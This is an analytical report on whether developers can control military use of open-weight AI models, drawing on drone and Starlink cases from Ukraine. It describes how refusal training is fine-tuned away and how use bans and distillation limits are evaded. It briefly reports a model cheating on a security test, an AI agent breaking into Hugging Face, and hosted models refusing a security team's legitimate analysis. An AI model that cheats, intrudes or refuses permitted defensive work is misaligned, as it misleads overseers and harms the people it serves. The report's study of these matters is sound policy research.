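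The record since 2024 supports the central complaint. Nearly all the uses documented in wreckage and tenders involve finding targets, analysing intelligence, attacking networks or handling documents. The V2U illustrates the problem with compute thresholds, because a model like YOLOv5 takes only a minute fraction of 10^26 operations to train, yet it may be choosing whom to attack. This does not show that the concern about mass-casualty weapons was misplaced, since a rare catastrophe can deserve attention even while a common use goes unregulated.

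Dismissing limits on open weights goes too far. Chinese researchers have trained imitations of hosted American models on those models' answers, but this takes effort, and a provider that notices the requests can block them. An army that downloads the weights gets the whole model without either obstacle.

Their main remedy is to keep personal data out of the training of commercial models and to restrict the export of models that contain it. This could make it harder for an enemy to identify and track individuals, which is the use they fear most. It would have done little about the V2U, which seems to look for vehicles and groups of people and does not need to identify individuals. They also suggest that armies may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models, because nobody can fully trace how those models were trained and an enemy may have tampered with them. Following this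 advice would be in an army's own interest, but the Chinese notices specify commercial models by name.

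## What a developer can still control after releasing weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can still enforce the licence, take down the download page and decide what to release next. Any other limits must be built into the model before release, when the developer can still choose the training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests and test it.

### Licences and acceptable-use policies

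An acceptable-use policy lists the uses of a model that its developer forbids. Llama's policy banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", according to TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*. Chinese researchers built the military assistant ChatBIT on Llama despite this ban, as GZERO Media noted. When Reuters reported the project on 1 November 2024, Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" (Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*). Meta does not seem to have gone further, and a lawsuit would have had to reach researchers in China who already had the weights.

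Three days later, Meta exempted US government agencies and their contractors from the ban. Deccan Herald names Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril among the companies involved. Xataka On reports that the exemption also covered similar organisations in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Meta's first examples, which resembled civilian office work, Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw the change partly as a move in the industry's argument over open models.

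The ban probably restrained only organisations that take licences seriously. Large American contractors announced their Llama projects after Meta allowed them, whereas the Chinese researchers published a paper about theirs while the ban still applied. Meta also has few ways to discover a breach. Its policy for Llama 3 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* give the same e-mail address for reporting violations. ChatBIT became known only because its makers described it publicly.

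Most of the popular open-weight models have no such ban. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. They found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model. Only 21.2 per cent had a use policy. Permissive licences leave little room for one because they grant these rights for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects any licence that restricts use in a particular field of activity.

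Some developers combine a permissive licence with a usage policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but does not mention it on their description pages, and the Apache licence on most of them may well override it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model, describes an Apache licence and a download page that records each user's agreement to a use policy. Others have stopped trying to restrict use. DeepSeek attached a list of restrictions to some earlier models, but tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, lists its V4 model among those with permissive licences. OpenAI's gpt-oss also has a permissive licence, so the US government has no usage policy to negotiate when it runs the model, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out.

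| Model | Developer's country | Terms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | United States | Own licence; no military use, except by the US and four allies | Chae and colleagues; Xataka On |
| Gemma (Google) | United States | Separate use policy, which the description page mentions | Chae and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | United States | Apache 2.0 | *The End of the Foundation Model Era* |
| Qwen | China | Mostly Apache 2.0; separate policy that the description pages omit | Chae and colleagues |
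| DeepSeek, earlier models | China | Own licence with a list of restrictions, or MIT for some smaller versions | Chae and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | Apache 2.0 or MIT | tianpan.co |
| Apertus 1.5 | Switzerland | Apache 2.0; users accept a policy before downloading | *Apertus 1.5* |

DeepSeek V4's licence does not ban a Chinese military office from installing the model. Even if a licence did, a court might not enforce the ban. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that no developer had ever sought damages or a court order over a breach of its terms of use. Developers had only suspended some accounts on hosted services. The paper argues that copyright probably does not cover the weights, which would leave the developer with nothing to license. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but US courts have often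 declined to enforce terms that a website merely links to. The Apertus download page addresses that problem for people who click to accept its terms, but someone who gets the file from a friend has not agreed to them.

Licence terms also tend to disappear as people build new models on old ones. A fine-tuned model inherits the original's abilities, but the restrictions remain visible only if each new developer repeats them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models on Hugging Face. The share that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps away from the original model. At that rate, only about one in eight would show it after four steps. After seven steps, public records were enough to determine the terms for only 9 per cent of models.

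Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in the weakness of licence terms, because the same terms discourage research and competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Such laws might bind a contractor at home, but a foreign army has no more reason to obey them than to obey a company's licence.

### Refusal training and how easily it comes off

Refusal training does not depend on courts, but someone who wants to remove it usually can. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to strip the safeguards from 21 open-weight language models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. They scored each altered model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. All 21 reached at least 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of their score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The limit on that loss matters because careless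 alteration can leave a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. All the models were fairly small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

OpenAI's researchers got a similar result with a much larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they retrained gpt-oss, before its release, to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it performed about as well on general benchmarks as before.

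Most users do not have to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* relays a 2026 warning from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability the larger the model is.

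An army may not need to remove a model's refusal training. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a biological weapon, but a request to shorten a report or translate an intercepted message looks harmless. Even in cybersecurity, where military and civilian skills are closest, Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss never refused their test challenges, which came from the kind of hacking competitions that also train defenders. A drone pilot had to install modified firmware to fly in a no-fly zone, but a staff officer can often use a language model unmodified. Refusal training doesn't apply to a vision model such as YOLO, which takes no requests.

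### Tamper-resistant training

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that withstand further training. One approach trains a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Another scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The aim is to make removing the safeguards nearly as expensive as training a new model.

Methods for making released models resist tampering have not worked well so far. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concluded that a few dozen training examples can undo current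 methods within minutes. The five hardened models in *TamperBench* fit this pattern.

Tamper-resistant training also has to block fine-tuning for harmful purposes while allowing the rest. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes changes the weights in much the same way as an army that fine-tunes it on field manuals. A safeguard that blocked the army would probably block the hospital too, and would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights.

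### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text they had filtered.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training text. For the final phase of training, a gentler filter sent suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original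 test, so they set aside questions that models could guess without knowing the subject.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. This is the best result any of these methods has achieved, but it is still modest, because the 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Casper and colleagues say such an attack may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether collecting the right training text would be a serious obstacle. A government laboratory could collect that text.

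Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on the dangerous questions when given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that a scrambling safeguard could prevent this, but none of their defences held when they both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

It is also uncertain how well the method works on large models. OpenAI roughly halved several biology data sets before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction. But halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this is weak evidence against a strict filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still relies on the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter models and names the cost of computing as the main drawback.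 The filter itself costs little, so most of the expense must come from training a model from scratch, which a developer would have to do to apply the filter to a finished model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Filtering suits biological weapons because most users never need the underlying biology, but it suits hacking poorly because network defenders need to know how attackers get in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that filtering is hard to get right for such dual-use information, though it considers filtering safer than the safeguards developers add later. For hosted models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one.

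Filtering training data is even less suited to preventing ordinary military uses. To stop a language model from drafting orders or translating intercepts, a developer would have to prevent it from learning to write and translate. A developer could leave tanks out of a vision model's training images, but both armies in Ukraine already add their own footage to the training data. Many organisations also connect their language models to a searchable store of documents, which allowed the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* to use information that had been removed from their training data.

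### Testing a model's worst case

Developers usually test the model they are about to release, with its refusals in place. Wallace and colleagues argued that for open weights they should test what a determined attacker could turn it into. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below the threshold.

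In biology, retraining helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. It still scored lower than OpenAI's hosted o3 model on three of the company's four tests and one point higher on the other. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The model solved many beginners' puzzles but could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints from the researchers.

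OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high capability, so it concluded that even a maliciously retrained gpt-oss was below it too. It also concluded that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. However, they used small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have produced a more capable model.

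They also pointed out that comparing each new model only with the last can miss a danger that builds up over many releases, even if each adds only a little. Tse and colleagues propose that developers set lower capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can add safeguards after release. The UK AI Security Institute rates curating the training data and running tests in which auditors can modify the model as its two most important techniques. Yet gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

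The attacker assumed in these tests is a poor stand-in for a large state, which can spend more than a few million dollars and may be able to train its own models. The tests also measure the potential for severe harm in biology and hacking, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at finding vehicles in drone footage or summarising intelligence. Withholding a model after such a test would stop armies from downloading it for ordinary tasks, but it would also stop hospitals and universities.

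### Staged release and removal from download sites

A developer can also release a model in stages. In August 2026 Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests, as Tse and colleagues describe. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer see how people use the model, but the developer still cannot control copies after publishing the weights.

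Developers might keep some control by releasing most of a model and running the rest on their own servers, which would let them cut users off. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that nobody yet knows how large the part would have to be to prevent this. Such a model also would not work on a drone that flies without a radio link, so an army would choose another model.

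After full release, a developer can ask a download site to remove the model. The UK AI Security Institute expects this to slow the model's spread, and suggests that developers also publish a safer replacement to make the withdrawn version obsolete sooner. That could work on hobbyists, who tend to want the newest model. An army that has installed the old version on an offline network and built its software around it has less reason to switch, and can retrain it instead.

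Download sites are now the main place to check who is getting a model, according to Tse and colleagues. Casper and colleagues report that these sites struggle to identify models that violate their rules. Hugging Face had more than 2 million public model repositories when Xu and colleagues counted them in October 2025. Altered copies can appear under new names, often without the original terms.

Researchers have developed ways to recognise these copies. They can compare weights to work out which model another descends from, or hide a watermark in the weights before release. Someone who recovers the computer from a crashed drone might be able to identify the public model it was running, if its software was not too well encrypted. This would help to establish who uses which models, but it would not stop other drones from running them.

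### What the provider of a hosted model can do

The provider of a hosted model can suspend an account or change the safeguards the same day, powers that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI has identified foreign adversaries using its systems for disinformation. A provider can even restrict its own government's use of a model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* contrasts Anthropic, which responded to official pressure by enforcing its usage policy and going to court, with OpenAI, whose open weights the government can use without any agreement.

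These powers depend on knowing who the customer is and what the customer is doing. Account checks have the weakness that let Russian terminals onto the Starlink whitelist, since the person who registers may not be the person who uses the service. The content of a request may not reveal the customer's purpose either. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing message, written to trick someone into revealing a password, that reads exactly like an innocent e-mail. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override its safeguards too.

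A provider may catch a customer too late to stop distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually by sending it a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of its Claude models in this way. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, quotes the accusation and questions whether distillation is illegal. Henderson and Lemley think terms against training a competing model are even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use.

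Anthropic competes with these three companies, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it can see the traffic on its own service. In May 2026, a Chinese military buyer named four model families for a network without internet access, and the same companies make three of them. If Anthropic is right, some of what those models can do may come from Claude. Anthropic cannot suspend anyone on that network.

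## How long controls hold and how long open-weight models lag

Users bypassed DJI's controls on its drones, and someone bypassed the Starlink whitelist within weeks. The table below compares such cases by time to bypass, the time between a control taking effect and its first documented defeat in practice. Firm dates come from dated announcements or publications, and approximate dates come from sources that give only a year, a rough period or a latest possible date. A cell is empty where nobody has documented a bypass.

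| Control | Imposed | First documented bypass | Time to bypass | Live connection to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI no-fly zones | 2013 (approx.) | June 2017 (firm) | About 4 years | No |
| DJI identification signal | 2017 (approx.) | 2018 (approx.) | About 1 year | No |
| DJI's repair of that signal | June 2022 (approx.) | Early 2023 (approx.) | Under a year | No |
| DJI sales halt | 26 April 2022 (firm) | No date, as supply never stopped | Effectively none | No |
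| Western chip sanctions, tightened | 2022 (approx.) | By mid-2025 (approx.) | At most about 3 years | No |
| China's first drone export rules | 1 September 2023 (firm) | By May 2025 (approx.) | At most 20 months | No |
| China's revised export rules | 18 November 2026 (firm) | | | No |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | 2023 (approx.) | June 2024 (firm) | At most 18 months | No |
| US ban on selling satellite images to Russia | February 2022 (firm) | | | For new images only |
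| Suspension of Ukraine's image accounts | By 7 March 2025 (firm) | | | For new images only |
| Planet's hold on Middle East images | 6 March 2026 (firm) | | | For new images only |
| Starlink speed limit | By 31 January 2026 (approx.) | | | Yes |
| Starlink whitelist | 4 February 2026 (firm) | February 2026 (approx.) | Under a month | Yes |
| Starshield speed cap | 13 October 2026 (firm) | | | Yes |

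Every control more than a few weeks old has a documented bypass if the vendor had no live connection, but among controls with a live connection, only the whitelist has one. This is weaker evidence for live connections than it seems, partly because two of those controls were so brief that there was little time to bypass them. By Ukraine's account the Starshield cap lasted ten days, and the suspension of Ukraine's image accounts probably lasted days too. Order records for Ukrainian sites also suggest, but don't prove, that Russia bought American images through intermediaries.

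Time to bypass is also a poor measure of a control's strength, because one falsely registered terminal counts the same as software that can unlock any number of drones. The whitelist disrupted a whole army's communications, yet by this measure it looks far weaker than the no-fly zones.

Because successful bypasses get reported and most prevented uses do not, the table can show roughly how soon a determined user got past a control but not what share of military use the control stopped.

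Refusal training in an open-weight model does not fit on this scale. OpenAI's researchers removed it from gpt-oss before the company released the model. Keeping the weights private does delay access, but only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The open-weight lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, is therefore the closest equivalent to time to bypass.

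### The lag in 2026

The usual way to measure the lag is to look back from the day an open-weight model's weights were published to the first day a publicly available hosted model scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

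The lag has not shrunk steadily. By the same method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

*Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found a larger gap, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models of the day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

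The most detailed study of hacking skills is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five tries at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a hosted model from February on the short tasks, but only one from the previous November on the long attack. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. Barry's later report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

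| What the tests cover | Lag | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 a month later | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | May 2026 | CAISI |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
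| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |

All of these lags fall between two and eight months. The table does not show which abilities spread fastest, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite.

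No one seems to have measured how far open-weight models lag on the tasks that matter most on a drone, such as spotting a vehicle under a camouflage net. The lag may be small, because the YOLO models that developers adapt for this are already public.

### Why benchmarks can mislead

The apparent lag can differ widely even within one field. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. The first result suggests no lag and the second a substantial one, though a test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score about the same.

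Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. But the margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the high end is above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken literally, this means the lag could have been anywhere from zero to more than eight months. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller, because errors in such an index tend to push all the scores in the same direction.

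Several things make the lag look shorter than it is. Developers can train models towards public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Models can also cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which a model did so, though hosted models may cheat as well. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, in which case measuring from public releases understates the lag.

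Other things make the lag look longer. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them, as a serious attacker would. It also gave every model the same number of attempts, although a full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with the hosted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek V4 Pro many more times. The extra attempts would help if the model had failed by bad luck, but not if it lacked the skill for a particular step.

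Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a trend line through one popular index and found that the gap would close on that date. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka happened to publish the figure of 93 days on 3 December.

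### The adaptation buffer

A delay of a few months can be useful even if everyone eventually gets the capability. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. The cost of reproducing an AI capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it, so Toner argued that governments should expect capabilities to spread and use the buffer to prepare.

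A simple formula shows how much preparation fits into the buffer. If L is the lag and D is the time defenders need, the share of the work they finish before the open release is the smaller of 1 and L/D. Take a lag of six months, which is within the range measured for hacking, and two values of D chosen purely for illustration:

- **D = 3 months**, for a company that has to install updates on its office computers. L/D is 2, so the share is 1, and the company finishes with three months to spare.
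- **D = 24 months**, for a hospital network that has to replace old equipment. L/D is 0.25, so the network has done a quarter of the work when the open model arrives.

An extra month of delay would let the hospital finish about four percentage points more of its work and would make no difference to the company. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do safety work, and a delay of that length would have added about two points for the hospital. If the lag fell to two months, roughly what Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company would finish two-thirds of its work and the hospital one-twelfth.

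This crude formula assumes that defenders start on the day the hosted model appears and work at a steady pace. If they fix the worst weaknesses first, a quarter of the work could remove much more than a quarter of the danger, but the unfinished three-quarters may still leave an attacker plenty of ways in.

The clearest real example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open-weight model with similar abilities arrived. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its cautious release worked and that a competitor's did not. The defenders' head start may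 also have been longer than the paper suggests, because GLM-5.3 came out in August and, by Barry's measure, its hacking ability matched hosted models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

D runs until the fixed software is on people's machines, and publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

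### Whom withholding delays

The L/D formula assumes that everyone waits for the same open release, but some people can get the capability in other ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically for three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders. While a laboratory withholds a model, the sophisticated adversaries might steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Defenders may be unable to afford these routes or unwilling to break the law.

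Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or vets its users
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

The model makes some strong assumptions. Each group's chance of obtaining a substitute stays constant over time and doesn't depend on whether other groups have obtained one. A substitute is either adequate or useless. Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from any open model, but some opportunistic attackers cannot. The best policy maximizes total benefit minus harm over time, with later effects counting for less. Releasing weights also carries a one-off penalty because nobody can recall them.

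If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. Its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the capability that an immediate release would add for the group at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, an immediate release would have given the adversaries 39 per cent of the capability's value to them and the defenders 50 per cent, so withholding deprives the defenders of a larger share.

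This holds whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders and the capability is equally useful to both. It reverses when defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. The result can also reverse when the capability is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from the release, because the capability is five times as valuable to them.

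Withholding a model's weights may be the better policy even when it mainly delays defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability. If their misuse does enough damage, or the one-time harm from losing control of the weights is large enough, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Otherwise, there may be a speed of substitution above which open release does more good than control.

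Early access helps defenders only if they are protected before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's illustrative rates, where the selected defenders need about five months on average, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If the defenders need two years on average and the adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

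Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of inputs. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they change with the range of inputs. Controlled access came out best in 32.3 per cent of combinations when Commey let the inputs vary more widely, and in 7.7 per cent when they varied less.

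Nobody has measured the rates that decide the result. Controls have hampered defenders in at least one case. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team asked hosted models to analyse the attack. The models refused because the material looked like offensive hacking, so the team ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey does not generalise from this case because nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how much the open model contributed.

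The weakest assumption is that the groups find substitutes independently. When Moonshot or Z.ai publishes weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day, and the open-weight lag is based on such releases. Sophisticated adversaries then have an advantage only if they already had an adequate substitute or can put the new model to use sooner. Hardware may let them use it sooner. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which a defence ministry can buy much more easily than a small hospital.

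## Where the comparison holds, where it fails, and the policies drawn from it

The record from Ukraine suggests an argument about open-weight models. Drone crews could remove the limits DJI built into its drones because they had the drones in hand, while SpaceX has kept a limit in force because it runs a service and its users have nothing to modify. Released weights, like drones, are in the user's hands, so limits a developer builds into them will fail, and a developer that wants lasting control has to keep the model on its own servers.

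### How well each step holds up

The claim about products has the most support. Every limit that DJI built into its drones failed on the battlefield, but only after someone was determined to remove it. Built-in controls may therefore still restrain most users, even though they fail against determined ones. Casual users can get around a model's controls more easily than a drone's. Russian soldiers had to go to a service centre for the "1001" firmware, but once someone has removed a model's refusals and posted the file, the next user only has to download it.

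The claim about services rests on far less evidence. Most of it comes from Starlink, which has no close rival, and even Starlink had some Russian terminals come back online through false registrations. A hosted model also leaks in a way that Starlink does not, because customers keep its answers and can train other models on them, which is called distillation. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

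Still, a provider can fix a leak for all its customers at once, which DJI could not do. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a single anonymous source, and companies can usually offer some explanation for a late product. But if the source is right, controls on American hosted models are already slowing the development of Chinese open-weight models.

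The strength of the comparison between open-weight models and drones depends on the kind of limit. Refusal training blocks something the model can already do, much as a no-fly zone did for drones. Filtering the training data leaves the ability out, which is more like selling a drone with a short range, because the user has to supply what is missing. The comparison is therefore sound for refusals and weaker for missing knowledge, though neither kind of limit hinders ordinary military work such as translation.

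Even if every step of the argument were right, whether developers should withhold their models would also depend on what the public would lose and whether another developer would soon publish one as good.

### What makes weights different from drones

An army has to keep replacing its drones, but it needs to download a model only once and can then copy the file for every unit for free. The model also runs without any further contact with its developer. Both differences make model weights harder to control than drones.

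Restricting a skill is also harder than restricting a location. A drone can check its position against the coordinates of a no-fly zone, but a model has no comparable way to detect whether the paragraph it is translating comes from a hospital or an intercepted radio call. Even with the position of every terminal, SpaceX could not draw a usable boundary between two armies. The difficulty grows as models become more general. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models able to control many types of robot become "misuse-ready", because misusing them takes less additional engineering.

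Large AI models are harder to use than civilian drones because they need many chips. A hobbyist can fly a Mavic straight from the box, but running Kimi K3 takes dozens of specialised chips, and training a successor takes far more. This obstacle shrinks over time for any given level of ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. People can now run smaller models on home computers with free software, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs its vision model on a single Nvidia module. A chip shortage therefore makes it harder to run the largest models and train new ones, but hardly affects the small models that armies already put on drones.

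In Ukraine the users were states at war, while much of the concern about open models involves small groups. Righetti and Boulanin point out that only a few well-resourced actors can make nuclear or biological weapons, whereas any motivated group can build an armed robot from open designs and shop-bought parts. The fear is that AI will make biological weapons easier for small groups to build too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory know-how in biology. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores are a warning sign more than a measure of danger, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

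Small groups have fewer engineers than an army, so a control that a state gets past in weeks may stop them altogether, unless someone else has already posted an altered copy of the model. But a control has to let less through to work against them. The Starlink whitelist succeeded even though some terminals got through, because an army needs thousands of connections. A group that has to succeed only once may need only one copy of a model.

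### Three technologies from one war

Three technologies from one war are weak evidence for any general claim. Most of the cases involve the same two armies, both of which had skilled engineers and a very strong motive to defeat controls.

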